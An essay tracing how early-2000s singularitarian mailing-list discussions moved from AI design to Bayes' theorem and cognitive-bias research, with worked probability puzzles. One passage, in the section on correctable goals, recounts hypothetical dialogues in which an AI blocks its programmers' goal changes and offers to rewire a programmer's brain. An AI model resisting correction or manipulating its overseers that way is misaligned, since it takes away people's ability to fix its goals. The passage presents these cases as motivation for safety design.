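# How early-2000s singularitarians turned from AI design to Bayesian reasoning and cognitive bias

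## What were singularitarians discussing in 2001, and which ideas does the story need?

Singularitarians expect smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world and want to bring it about safely. The name comes from the Singularity, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) defined as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. Around 2001, they did much of their arguing on two mailing lists. Extropians was a general list about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind. SL4 was for discussing the consequences of superintelligence. Their discussions of AI were mostly about how to build one.

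By 2006 Yudkowsky, the most prolific singularitarian writer, was publishing essays on Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. He had also drafted a book chapter on biases that distort people's judgments of catastrophe. This shift from AI design came before the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which later spread both subjects.

Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, also wrote on SL4, about business as well as theory. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, Goertzel (2001) followed up conversations at that June's Extro 5 conference by offering list members a stake in a new firm that would apply Webmind's AI to data on genes and proteins.

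The AI threads ranged from philosophy of mind to volunteer programming. In *Contextualizing seed-AI proposals*, Fehlinger (2001) told the Extropians that he had spent three years looking for any sign of a consensus on how humanlike AI would arise. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that his own design was neither symbolic (working on explicit logical tokens) nor connectionist (working through networks of simple neuron-like units), and that the choice between them was a false dichotomy that had helped to cripple the field. In another Extropians thread that April, *Making HAL Your Pal*, a subscriber posting as Arctic Fox (2001) sent readers to SL4 for discussion of an open-source "seed AI" and of how the Institute should handle the media. Atkins (2001), the Institute's director, quoted a correspondent there who wanted anyone keen to start coding to pick a module such an AI would need and write it in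 any language.

### Designs for a mind

A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced instructions for building one: "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." One of the proposals was a "codic cortex", a sense for program code equivalent to the human visual cortex, which picks out simple features of a scene and assembles them into more complex ones. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explained a few days later that the AI would notice low-level features of code first and high-level ones last. This sense would not turn goals into programs, just as eyesight does not decide where to walk. List members were still discussing the idea nine months later. Schoon (2001), in *Codic Cortex*, was answering Anders Sandberg, who had asked how anyone would convert a question like "How do I build a nanoassembler?"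 into a halting problem, a question about whether some program ever finishes running.

Yudkowsky set out the theory at length in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI, 2001). *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message to SL4 that August, gives the clearest account of the order of work he had in mind. He wanted the parts to run first in isolation and then together to produce one "choreographed" thought. Programmers would choose that thought in advance and set up the general machinery to work through it, with no special-case code to fake the result. They would then hand-code the concept of "three billiard balls", work up to "three sets of four billiard balls", and try "number". Next they would delete the concept of three and see whether the system could form it again, first with help and later unaided, in a model world where the concept was obviously useful.

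He guessed that a system partway down this list could learn tic-tac-toe. A few milestones later, the AI rewrites itself in machine code, and the next task "is essentially the Singularity". The message does not describe a running program, and the distance between those two milestones is enormous. He thought he knew how to build parts that would be sufficient for a "hard takeoff", meaning self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until it has far surpassed human intelligence. But he did not know which of those parts were necessary, so he saw that he could not rule out a takeoff before they were all in place, and that the safety work had to come early.

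The theory became more academic the following year. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a paper for a book that Goertzel was co-editing, Yudkowsky (2002) divided a mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He asked the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. Most people get an image within a second, perhaps a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. To produce it, the mind must select shape (not colour or line width) as the relevant part of "triangular", fit a flat figure to a solid object, and perhaps notice that sharp glass cuts. A program that stores "light bulb" only as a token linked to other tokens lacks the information to do this.

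In Yudkowsky's other illustration, researchers who do not know how a processor adds try to build an expert system for arithmetic by storing facts, such as that two and two make four and that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven. For 32-bit numbers, the table would need eighteen billion billion entries. A processor avoids this by working one level down, on the bits. Yudkowsky conceded that the analogy was partly unfair and that it did not prove that real AI projects had failed for this reason.

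He also blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle that would explain intelligence as a few equations explain much of physics. He thought intelligence came from many specialised parts, and that researchers had wasted decades testing one supposed essence after another. Someone with this view would have little reason to look for the laws of thought in Bayes' theorem.

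### Goals that an AI could correct

The safety half of the programme was "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for an AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it grows more capable. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explained the idea at nearly book length. Goertzel called the paper the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

Yudkowsky deliberately planned for the worst case, in which an AI might reach superintelligence in weeks or hours and its programmers had made fundamental philosophical errors. He was being conservative in the way an engineer is when designing a toll bridge. The engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, whereas someone making a conservative forecast of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic.

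That second assumption shaped the design. He distinguished three problems: content was getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition was making it able to learn what Friendliness is, and structure was making it *want* to learn. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Since programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, a list of rules was little use unless the AI would help repair it.

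An AI with an ordinary goal system has no reason to help its programmers change its goals. Suppose it has three ultimate goals, or "supergoals", and the programmers want to delete the third. If the AI blocks the change, its future self will pursue all three goals; if it allows the change, its future self will pursue only two. The AI judges both futures by its current goals, so it prefers to block the change. In one of the dialogues in *Creating Friendly AI*, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI sets about turning the universe into copies of him. It ignores his protests because revising the goal would mean fewer copies. An obvious fix is to make the programmer's satisfaction the real goal, but in the next dialogue the AI responds to that goal by offering to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction.

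Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics". The AI would treat its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself that the programmers were trying to describe, rather than as a definition of what is right. It would assign those hypotheses probabilities short of certainty, so a correction from the programmers would be evidence about the goal it already had. Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount by which a correction should change those probabilities.

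### Bayes' theorem and its place in the design

Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. Write P(H) for the probability of H before the evidence comes in, which is the *prior*, and P(H|E) for its probability once E is known, the *posterior*. P(E|H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. In its ordinary form the theorem reads:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Two urns look alike, but 3 in 4 balls are red in the first and 1 in 4 in the second. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws a red ball from it. The prior for the first urn is 1/2, and the chance of red from that urn is 3/4. The overall chance of red is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The posterior for the first urn is therefore (3/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 3/4.

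The odds form gets there faster. It compares two hypotheses directly:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1, which is the same probability of 3/4 as before. If we put the ball back, shake the urn and draw red again, the odds become 9 to 1. The prior matters as much as the evidence. If the first urn had started with only 1 chance in 10, its prior odds would have been 1 to 9, and one red ball would have raised them to 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent.

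Yudkowsky put the same calculation inside his AI. The AI thinks some action X is probably Friendly, with a prior of 90 per cent, and waits to see what the programmer types. He imagined 100,000 possible worlds and counted how many fell under each combination of truth and report. Turning his counts into percentages gives this:

| What the programmer types | Chance if X is Friendly | Chance if X is unFriendly | Posterior that X is Friendly |
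|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 80% | 1% | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 0.01% | 90% | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 19.99% | 9% | 95.24% |

One sentence from the programmer for or against X nearly settles the question, even when the prior strongly favours the opposite answer. Silence is slight evidence in favour of X, because this programmer complains about bad actions more reliably than he praises good ones.

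Yudkowsky himself found a weakness in the scheme. The figures depend on the AI's belief that programmers know what Friendliness is, and the AI holds that belief because programmers typed it in. If the AI considers the hypothesis that they are lying or deluded, no amount of typing shifts the prior, because lying programmers would type much the same reassurances as honest ones and the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. He also warned that a system could adjust numbers attached to its goals without treating those goals as guesses about anything, in which case the numbers would not be probabilities even if they were called that.

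Two further devices were meant to help. An "anchor" covered the case where a programmer feels that something is wrong but cannot fully explain why. The AI would suppose that a valid reason probably exists and look for it. Adding anchors everywhere would not make programmers safer, because the AI would infer that their nervousness lay behind all of them, and a single doubt about that nervousness would undermine every anchor. "Causal validity semantics" went further and had the AI trace its goals back through the events that produced them. If it means to type "friendly" and a stray "q" lands in the middle, it deletes the "q". It should treat a bug that crept in between the programmers' intentions and its own code the same way. Yudkowsky (2002) said in a later SL4 message about *Creating Friendly AI* that he had wanted a strategy that would "always" work, despite any problem he could imagine.

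He later threw these designs out. They matter here because they already included Bayes' theorem in June 2001, worked through to two decimal places, as part of a machine. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in those days he collected methods like tools for a toolbox, and that Bayes' rule was "a really neat tool". He wrote this seven years later and says in the same essay that he is bad at remembering the order of events, but his account fits the documents well.

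### Probability as a standard for people

Statisticians accept Bayes' theorem, which follows from the axioms of probability, but they disagree about which claims it can be applied to. For a *frequentist*, a probability is the share of trials in which an outcome occurs over a long run. The coin toss that picked the urn therefore has a probability, but a one-off claim such as "this AI will turn out Friendly" doesn't, because it is either true or false. For a *Bayesian*, a probability is a degree of belief, so one-off claims have probabilities too, and the theorem applies to them.

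Yudkowsky says he discovered that he was a Bayesian through a puzzle. A mathematician says, "I have two children, and at least one of them is a boy," and the puzzle asks how likely it is that both are boys. One method excludes families with two girls and counts the rest, which gives 1/3. Yudkowsky objected that a parent of one boy and one girl might just as easily have mentioned the girl. If such a parent mentions the girl half the time, the answer is 1/2. Someone told him that orthodox statisticians would reject this step, since nobody can know how often mathematicians say such things. He replied that counting families also assumes a probability, because it treats a parent of one boy and one girl as certain to mention the boy. He has a point, but a careful frequentist could answer that the question has no answer until someone describes how the remark came about.

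The Bayesian view has its own weakness in the choice of priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2001) separates objective Bayesians, who think that reason constrains the choice, from subjective Bayesians, who require little more than consistency. Subjective Bayesians can cite proofs that people with different priors will converge as they share more observations. But those proofs assume that people already agree on a good deal, and they do not guarantee convergence in any reasonable time.

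The best-known argument that beliefs should obey the laws of probability is the Dutch Book. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent sure that it will not. By her own odds, she should pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it doesn't. She would then have spent $1.20 and would get back exactly $1, whatever the weather. Because she could refuse to bet, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a milder reading, in which the sure loss is a sign that beliefs like hers can lead a person to act against her own ends when logic alone would have shown her a better option.

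Psychologists applied this standard in *heuristics and biases*, the research programme that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as judging how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. Shortcuts are quick and often good enough, but they can push many people's answers wrong in the same direction. This is a cognitive bias, which LessWrong's *RAZ Glossary* defines as a systematic error that stems from the way human reasoning works, rather than from ignorance or misinformation. To call an answer an error, an experimenter needs a correct answer to compare it with. That is hard for uncertain events, because the event may never happen and a good guess can still lose. Probability theory lets experimenters judge answers without relying on the outcome. With urns, Bayes' theorem gives the exact figure. Even where no exact figure exists,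 the laws of probability rule out certain sets of answers. For example, a detailed event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it, so someone who ranks them the other way round has made a mistake whatever happens.

No human being fully meets this standard. Taken strictly, the laws of probability require a person to see every logical consequence of what she believes, and most Bayesians treat that as an ideal to approach. The psychologists made the more specific claim that people fall short in particular, repeatable ways, which an experimenter can predict before asking the question.

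## How did Bayes' theorem and bias research enter the discussion between 2001 and 2003?

Yudkowsky credits a puzzle in the Extropians archive with showing him he was a Bayesian. It was posted as entertainment on 4 May 2001, when Corbin (2001), in *Fun with Bayes' Theorem*, gave list members four probability problems. He printed the theorem above them and added that it probably wouldn't help solve them.

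In the second problem, a man with a young daughter learns that his wife is pregnant again. He tells a mathematician that he has two children and that one of them is a girl, and asks how likely it is that the other is a boy. Five days later Corbin gave the answer as 2/3.

Corbin reached that answer by counting families. The father's remark rules out families with two boys, and if boys and girls are equally likely, two-thirds of the remaining families include a boy. In the version Yudkowsky remembered in 2008, the question is the chance that both children are of the sex mentioned, so the same counting gives 1/3.

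Galecki (2001) objected first. He took "one" and "the other" to mean that the father had a particular child in mind, which makes the second child equally likely to be a boy or a girl. But he also said that the father need not have picked the child at random. This leaves his argument incomplete, because a father who always picks a girl when he has one gives the mathematician different information than a father who picks his elder child.

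On 11 May, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *I strongly disagree with Lee's answer* that nobody could solve the riddle without knowing how the father decides what to say. He added that the riddle had bothered him for twelve years and that he could finally explain why.

Take 400 fathers of two children and give them two different habits of speech:

| Family | Fathers | Say "one is a girl" if they mention a girl whenever they can | Say "one is a girl" if they report on a child picked at random |
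|---|---|---|---|
| Two boys | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Two girls | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of these speakers who have a boy | | 200/300 = 2/3 | 100/200 = 1/2 |

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the prior odds of "one of each" against "two girls" are 2 to 1. With the first habit, both kinds of father are certain to make the remark, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 2 to 1. With the second habit, a father of one boy and one girl makes the remark only half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1/2 and the odds fall to 1 to 1. More generally, if such a father mentions the girl with probability q, the chance that the other child is a boy is 2q/(2q + 1). If he always talks about his son when he has one, q is 0, and a remark about a girl means that he has no son.

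Yudkowsky gave a similar extreme case with a quiz show. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another and shows that it is empty. Most contestants who know the standard riddle will switch to the remaining door. This host knows that, so he opens an empty door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, which means that switching always loses.

The simplest fix is to have the mathematician ask the father whether at least one child is a girl. Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out that this makes it an entirely different problem. Every truthful father with a girl must now say yes, so 2/3 is correct. MathPages' *At Least One Girl* works through the case where the father chooses at random, and also gets 1/2.

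Corbin's own third and fourth problems depend on the same point. The third is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens one of the two curtains the contestant did not choose and reveals a junk prize. In the fourth, a castaway is dismantling one of three shacks in search of gold when lightning destroys another, revealing that it held none. Both problems eliminate one of three places, but Corbin gave the place that was neither chosen nor eliminated a 2/3 chance in the third problem and a 1/2 chance in the fourth. This is right, because the host knew where the prize was and avoided it, while the lightning could have hit the shack with the gold. So Corbin already accepted, at least in these two problems, that how a person learns a fact can change what follows from it.

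He would not accept it for the father. Corbin said that Yudkowsky was answering like a statistician, whereas a mathematician cares only whether the father's statement is true. Corbin later wrote that King Herod might have ordered all parents of girls to come forward, or a parent might toss his children in the air and report on the first to land, but that mathematics was the art of ignoring such possibilities.

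This convention is reasonable for textbook exercises, and most readers of such puzzles know it, but it still relies on assumptions, which he thought it avoided. His calculation works only if every parent of at least one girl is equally likely to be the man in the mathematician's office. Yudkowsky made the better argument when he wrote that the parents to count are those who do make the remark, rather than those who could.

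### "There are non-Bayesians?"

The term "Bayesianism" entered the argument late on 13 May, when Corbin said he suspected it came in where Yudkowsky assumed the parents chose at random what to say. Corbin rather liked the way Bayesians assumed priors without evidence, since it let them answer questions that other people avoided, but he thought that here they were adding things the puzzle didn't need. Yudkowsky replied that this was fine except when it gave the wrong answer.

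Two days later Corbin mentioned that he had always felt left out of the controversy between Bayesians and non-Bayesians, and hoped he had now joined it. Yudkowsky replied half an hour later, "There are non-Bayesians?" He said he had never heard of any, or of a controversy, and that where he came from, "Bayesian reasoning" was practically a synonym for "normative rationality", meaning the way people ought to reason.

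Through Google, Corbin found a web page that described "two armed camps" of statisticians who had been divided for over sixty years. The page quoted a joke that a frequentist uses impeccable logic to answer the wrong question, while a Bayesian answers the right one by making assumptions nobody can fully believe. On 19 May Yudkowsky admitted that he had been caught out, saying he had thought the non-Bayesians were "hunted down and exterminated years ago, like the Sith", the villains of *Star Wars*.

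Yudkowsky conceded that the dispute existed but did not change his position on it. He saw a frequentist as a Bayesian who makes very odd assumptions about priors, and could think of no natural way to describe a Bayesian as an odd frequentist. He argued that a problem has no answer without some set of priors, so people should state theirs where others can challenge them. Corbin suggested that frequentists were perhaps making no assumptions rather than odd ones, though he granted that only scruples, or more likely dogmatism, kept them from making reasonable ones. He was also unsure that anyone needed a general theory. The children puzzle supports Yudkowsky's view, but it does not show which prior to choose when there is no obvious symmetry, and that was the frequentists' main complaint.

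*My Bayesian Enlightenment* gets the main points right. It repeats the astonished question in nearly the same words and keeps the distinction between a parent who volunteers the remark and one who answers a question. But it changes the father with a girl to a mathematician with a boy. Yudkowsky seems to have already been confusing two riddles in 2001, since his first reply that year mentioned a "mathematician's daughters" puzzle that Corbin had never posed.

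A more important difference is that in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he is not sure whether he knew the name of Bayes's rule at the time, but the thread shows that he did. The name was in the subject line, he asked for "priors" in his first message, and he argued "from a Bayesian perspective" several hours before Corbin brought up Bayesianism. So in May 2001 he already knew the rule and its vocabulary, and his discovery was that the rule had opponents.

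Yudkowsky knew the vocabulary but was still not cautious about numbers. That October he described himself to the Extropians as "quantitative and probabilistic" and gave a probability curve for the date of the Singularity. It peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5 per cent at 2005 and 2020, assuming that the world went on more or less as usual and that the Singularity Institute existed. Such a curve can look rigorous even when nobody has checked how often its author's previous curves were right. By 2006 he was calling another of his own estimates of this kind gibberish.

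### The theorem beneath all thinking

In May 2001 Yudkowsky claimed that the human brain runs on "folk Bayesian reasoning", then withdrew the sentence, calling it lousy. He said instead only that, in one particular puzzle, the Bayesian answer was closer to how people think than the mathematician's answer. By August 2002 he went much further, writing on the SL4 mailing list that he could see the theorem flowing beneath the surface of all cognition, like blood beneath skin.

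A reader who signed himself Christian L. found this ridiculous. He had read in his probability textbook that no theorem had been misused so much by so many as Bayes' theorem, and he could not see why anyone would write poetry about it. He doubted that Yudkowsky understood it, so he set him an exercise from the book. In a certain country, 10 per cent of people are X and 90 per cent are Y, and 80 per cent of Xs and 1 per cent of Ys are tall. Yudkowsky had to work out the probability that a tall person whom a tourist met at random was an X.

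"Obviously 80/89," answered Yudkowsky. Out of 1,000 people, 100 are Xs and 80 of those are tall, while 900 are Ys and 9 of those are tall. He said he didn't know what the question was meant to prove, and it is hard to disagree. The exercise shows that he could apply the theorem, which has no bearing on whether all thinking is an application of it. He also pasted in part of an unfinished essay about a cancer test, and said that a small but growing movement in science wanted to replace Karl Popper's view of proof with a Bayesian one. (Popper held that theories earn their standing by surviving attempts to refute them.)

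Goertzel, who used probability in his own AI system, Novamente, raised the more serious challenge the next day. Christian L. had asked whether the controversy was really about how people set their priors. Goertzel agreed that it often was, and added that the choice between Bayesian and other statistical methods often came down to taste. A Bayesian has to make some rough assumption about priors, while someone using the other methods has to make one about the shape of the distribution that the data come from.

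He also raised a difficulty that mostly didn't come up in the puzzles on these lists. The theorem is easy to apply to one piece of evidence, but applying it correctly to three requires the probability of the second given the first, and of the third given the first two. Programmers simplify the calculation by assuming the pieces are independent, which is sometimes false. If one newspaper copied its report of a bankruptcy from another, the two reports only weakly support each other, and a program that multiplies their likelihood ratios as if they were independent will assign the bankruptcy far too high a probability.

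One response is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run between events and never loop back. The arrows show direct dependencies between events, so the program can treat the rest as independent once it has accounted for those links. Goertzel objected that real stores of knowledge often don't break down into such a tidy hierarchy. Novamente used his team's own method, Probabilistic Term Logic, which did not require all inferences to share one consistent probability model. Each inference could have its own model, and the models overlapped.

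In Novamente, these methods worked alongside perception, action and other processes that Goertzel's team did not think of as probabilistic. Yudkowsky had pointed out that one could in principle describe all these processes in terms of probability. Goertzel agreed, but said he didn't "find this observation all that useful".

He had a good point about engineering. A programmer who learns that a process approximates Bayes' theorem still doesn't know how to store a million facts or which of them to ignore. But knowing this might help her judge the approximation, because she needs a correct answer to compare it with before she can tell a harmless shortcut from a bad one. Nobody in the August thread tested whether it helped in practice, and neither man had a finished AI.

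In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had probably started to see cognition as having "Bayes-structure" before he gave up his old AI designs. The blood-beneath-skin remark in this exchange shows that he held some form of this view by August 2002, the same year as his paper warning AI researchers against looking for a single essence of intelligence.

### Jaynes, eggs and rubella

E. T. Jaynes was a physicist who treated probability as an extension of logic, and Yudkowsky came to regard his work as decisive. In October 2002, though, it was Corbin who posted two passages from an early Jaynes book to the Extropians list, for anyone who, like him, was still struggling to understand how the world came to be divided into Bayesians and non-Bayesians. Yudkowsky replied in two lines that there were no non-Bayesians, only people who didn't understand how they were using Bayes' theorem.

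Corbin preferred the previous year's joke, which he slightly misquoted, leaving out the mention of the Sith. He hoped people could eventually drop the word "Bayesian" from phrases like "Bayesian probability", since Jaynes had said that probability was just common sense.

Yudkowsky's two-line claim was tested on a small scale the following March. He had given the list a problem about a barrel of plastic eggs, some with pearls inside. Forty per cent of all the eggs are blue and the rest are red, 5/13 of the eggs with pearls are blue, and 20 per cent of all the eggs are both red and empty. The task was to find the probability that a blue egg contains a pearl.

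The numbers look awkward because they are not the ones the usual formula uses. Of all the eggs, 60 per cent are red and 20 per cent are red and empty, so 40 per cent are red with pearls. Those are 8/13 of the eggs with pearls, so 65 per cent of all the eggs contain pearls. The other 25 per cent with pearls are blue. Since 40 per cent of the eggs are blue, the probability that a blue egg contains a pearl is 25/40, or 5/8.

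Lee Daniel Crocker got 5/8 and said he hadn't done anything Bayesian. Yudkowsky pointed to Crocker's last step, in which he divided the share of eggs that were blue and contained pearls by the share that were blue. That division is a way of writing Bayes' theorem. The usual formula only adds steps to calculate those two shares, and the calculation can start from any three of the relevant probabilities as long as none of them follows from the other two.

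He was right about the arithmetic, but his example doesn't separate Bayesians from frequentists. A frequentist would divide the same two numbers, because the barrel has real proportions and nobody has to invent a prior. According to the web page Corbin found in 2001, non-Bayesians generally accept the formula when the priors come with the data. If everyone who divides correctly is a Bayesian, there are indeed no non-Bayesians, and the word no longer distinguishes the two sides of the dispute that puzzled Corbin.

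By July 2003, Corbin wanted more problems to solve. In *More Hard Problems Using Bayes' Theorem, Please*, Corbin (2003) complained that his textbooks weren't challenging enough and said that the best problems he knew had come from the list. In one of the five he listed, a nurse has counted two boys in a nursery, but not the girls, when someone brings in a new baby. She then picks a baby at random, and it is a boy. If the newcomer is a boy, there are three boys she could have picked, and if it is a girl, there are two. The unknown number of girls affects both cases equally and cancels out, so the chance that the newcomer is a girl is 2/5.

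Another of the five problems, taken from a psychology paper that Gerd Gigerenzer co-wrote, caused trouble. The task was to find how likely a child is to have deformities if its mother had rubella during pregnancy. In the problem, one newborn in a hundred has deformities traceable to an illness of the mother. The chance that the mother had rubella is 50 per cent for those children and 10 per cent for healthy ones. Yudkowsky calculated the answer as 0.005/0.104, or about 4.8 per cent.

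Corbin replied that he had plugged in the numbers without reading the sentences. The 1 per cent covers only deformities caused by the mother's illness, whereas the question asks about deformities in general. Dan Fabulich agreed, and added that nobody can work out how common deformities are without a figure for the other deformities. Yudkowsky conceded that the wording was imperfect but still thought the meaning was evident. The roles were reversed from the children puzzle, since Yudkowsky now accepted the answer the setter plainly intended while the others insisted on the literal wording.

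Corbin also complained that the paper listed as "non-Bayesian" a method in which people multiply the probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis. Corbin thought this was absurd, since the multiplication is valid. It gives the probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true, which is 0.005 in the rubella problem. But the final answer also requires dividing by the overall probability of the evidence, and someone who skips that step is off by a factor of nearly ten.

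Yudkowsky explained that the psychologists were not taking sides in statistics. In the field of heuristics and biases, he wrote, "non-Bayesian" is a standard term for "wrong answer", and it referred to errors that both Bayesians and frequentists would recognise. This helps explain his surprise in 2001. He described the role of Bayesian reasoning as "normative rationality" then, and in 2003 he used the same phrase for its role in this branch of psychology. He may have picked up the phrase from psychology before he knew that statisticians disagreed, although he could equally have met it in writing on AI or cognitive science.

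He sent Corbin to his own introductory essay on the theorem and then to a set of Jaynes's lectures that were free online. Corbin had mild doubts about Jaynes. He wanted clear cases in which Bayesians and non-Bayesians disagree, and he feared that Jaynes's examples would all concern technical matters such as unbiased estimators. Later that day Corbin called Jaynes "quite the guy" and planned to buy his big book, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. The harsher words in that message came from an Amazon review by Michael Hardy, which Corbin had copied. Hardy found many flaws in Jaynes and expected that statisticians would have better reasons than pure mathematicians to disagree with him, but he thought Jaynes's message was important. Corbin was most pleased that Hardy classed Jaynes as an "objective" Bayesian, since the word "subjective" used to drive Corbin crazy.

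### A web page, an email and a book

The July 2003 message shows that Yudkowsky knew bias research well enough by then to explain its jargon. He joked that he was using the availability heuristic, because he couldn't think of a time when Gigerenzer had joined the statisticians' dispute. He twice described from memory how he had come across the field, and the two accounts don't quite match.

The earlier one is in the book chapter on biases that he had drafted by 2006. He says there that he found a casual, unreferenced online description of an overconfidence result. Such results show that people are wrong far more often than their stated confidence allows. He was so incredulous that he asked the author whether the experiment was real, and the author referred him to *Judgment Under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases*, a volume of research papers that Kahneman, Paul Slovic and Tversky edited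 in 1982.

In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, the description of the experiment is on a web page that someone had converted from PowerPoint slides introducing behavioural economics. In this account too, Yudkowsky emails the author to ask if the experiment was real, but here the author sends back a scan of a 1973 paper by Tversky and Kahneman.

Both accounts could be true, since an author who sends a scan might also mention the book. If only one is, the earlier account is easier to believe, because it is two years closer to the event and the book has a good deal on overconfidence. The 1973 paper by Tversky and Kahneman that his chapter cites is about availability, so it would have been a strange answer to a question about overconfidence. He may also have got the year wrong, because Tversky and Kahneman published an article in 1974 with the same title as the book.

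The accounts agree that he found the research by accident. He did not follow it up at once. According to the 2008 essay, he put the subject on a list of things to look into. He had no easy access to a university library and had decided to get along without anything that wasn't online. Emil Gilliam, who knew him from the mailing lists, was annoyed by this policy and bought him the book. Gilliam later recalled that he had been annoyed in 2002 or 2003, that he had meant the book as a donation to the Singularity Institute, and that he had never read it himself.

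The messages and recollections, though limited, support the order of events in the 2008 essay. The puzzle came in May 2001, the book probably came in 2002 or 2003, and Yudkowsky knew the subject well by July 2003. They don't show when he read Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, which he says changed his mind about how to design an AI. He was unsure whether he had read it before or after he realised how badly his earlier work had gone wrong. In July 2003 he recommended the lectures over *Probability Theory*, saying they were free and easier to follow, but this doesn't show whether he had finished it.

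### One man's interest or the list's?

Yudkowsky did not introduce the Extropians to Bayes' theorem. Corbin started the threads of May 2001 and July 2003, posted the Jaynes quotations in between, and used problems like these in a class he was teaching. Galecki disputed the children puzzle before Yudkowsky did. During the 2001 thread another member, Amara Graps, referred people to her 1999 email about Bayesian methods in science. Most of these people treated the theorem as a source of good puzzles or a useful statistical method, and they could enjoy it without changing their minds about anything else.

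Yudkowsky made the larger claim that the theorem underlies all thinking. In the replies on SL4 in August 2002, Christian L. mocked it and Goertzel was politely indifferent. The link to psychology was also mostly Yudkowsky's. Corbin had read at least some of Gigerenzer's paper, but he was looking for exercises and thought its talk of "non-Bayesian" answers was a mistake about probability. Yudkowsky told him that a whole field studied such errors.

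A handful of threads with about ten participants is thin evidence about two busy lists, and other members may have been reading the same psychology without posting about it. But Yudkowsky was still introducing the subject in 2006, when he sent his chapter on biases to SL4, the Extropians' chat list and several other groups. In *Two draft papers*, he described heuristics and biases to them as "the experimental psychology of reproducible errors of human judgment". By then at least one member was ready to argue. That August, Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, answered an extract about the conjunction fallacy under a heading about what happens when humans are not perfectly rational.

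## What do the essays on Bayes' theorem teach, and does the method work?

The unfinished essay Yudkowsky pasted into his August 2002 reply to Christian L. was about a cancer test. One per cent of North Americans have cancer. The test misses 2 per cent of the people who have it (false negatives) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the people who don't (false positives). Someone tests positive and wants to know how likely she is to have cancer.

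Out of 10,000 people, 100 have cancer, and 98 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 990 also test positive. Only 98 of these 1,088 positive results are correct, so someone who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of having cancer.

Yudkowsky thought many students accept this figure without understanding it. They start with 1 per cent, hear that the test is 90 per cent accurate, and replace the first number with the second. Then a teacher tells them that a strange theorem turns their 90 per cent into 9. He suggested they imagine the test result sliding the probability up or down from its starting point. A positive result moves it from 1 per cent to 9.007 per cent, and a negative one moves it to 0.0224 per cent. Someone who swapped numbers after a negative result would replace 1 per cent with the 2 per cent rate of false negatives and conclude that testing negative had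 doubled her risk.

How far the probability slides depends on both error rates. If the test caught only 60 per cent of cancers and still flagged 10 per cent of healthy people, a positive result would raise the probability to 2/35, or 5.7 per cent. The picture helps people avoid swapping, but it doesn't show how far the probability should slide. The original test moves someone who starts at 1 per cent by 8 percentage points, and someone who starts at 50 per cent by about 41. By the following year, Yudkowsky had a better scale for measuring these shifts.

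### The mammography problem

*An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2003) looks like the finished version of the draft, since it keeps the sliding picture and some of the same wording. The reader needs only to add, multiply and divide. Yudkowsky put the formula near the end because he had found that people who saw it first got confused about which letter went where. He now tells visitors to read a newer guide on the website Arbital instead, and some of the essay's interactive diagrams no longer work.

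The main problem concerns women aged forty who go for routine screening. One per cent of them have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and for 9.6 per cent of the women without it. A woman has a positive mammogram, and the reader has to find the probability that she has cancer. For 10,000 women, the numbers work out like this:

| | Positive mammogram | Negative mammogram | Total |
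|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

The answer is 80/1,030, or 7.8 per cent. According to Yudkowsky, only about 15 per cent of doctors get this right, and most estimate between 70 and 80 per cent. They seem to confuse the share of women with cancer who test positive, which is 80 per cent, with the share of women testing positive who have cancer.

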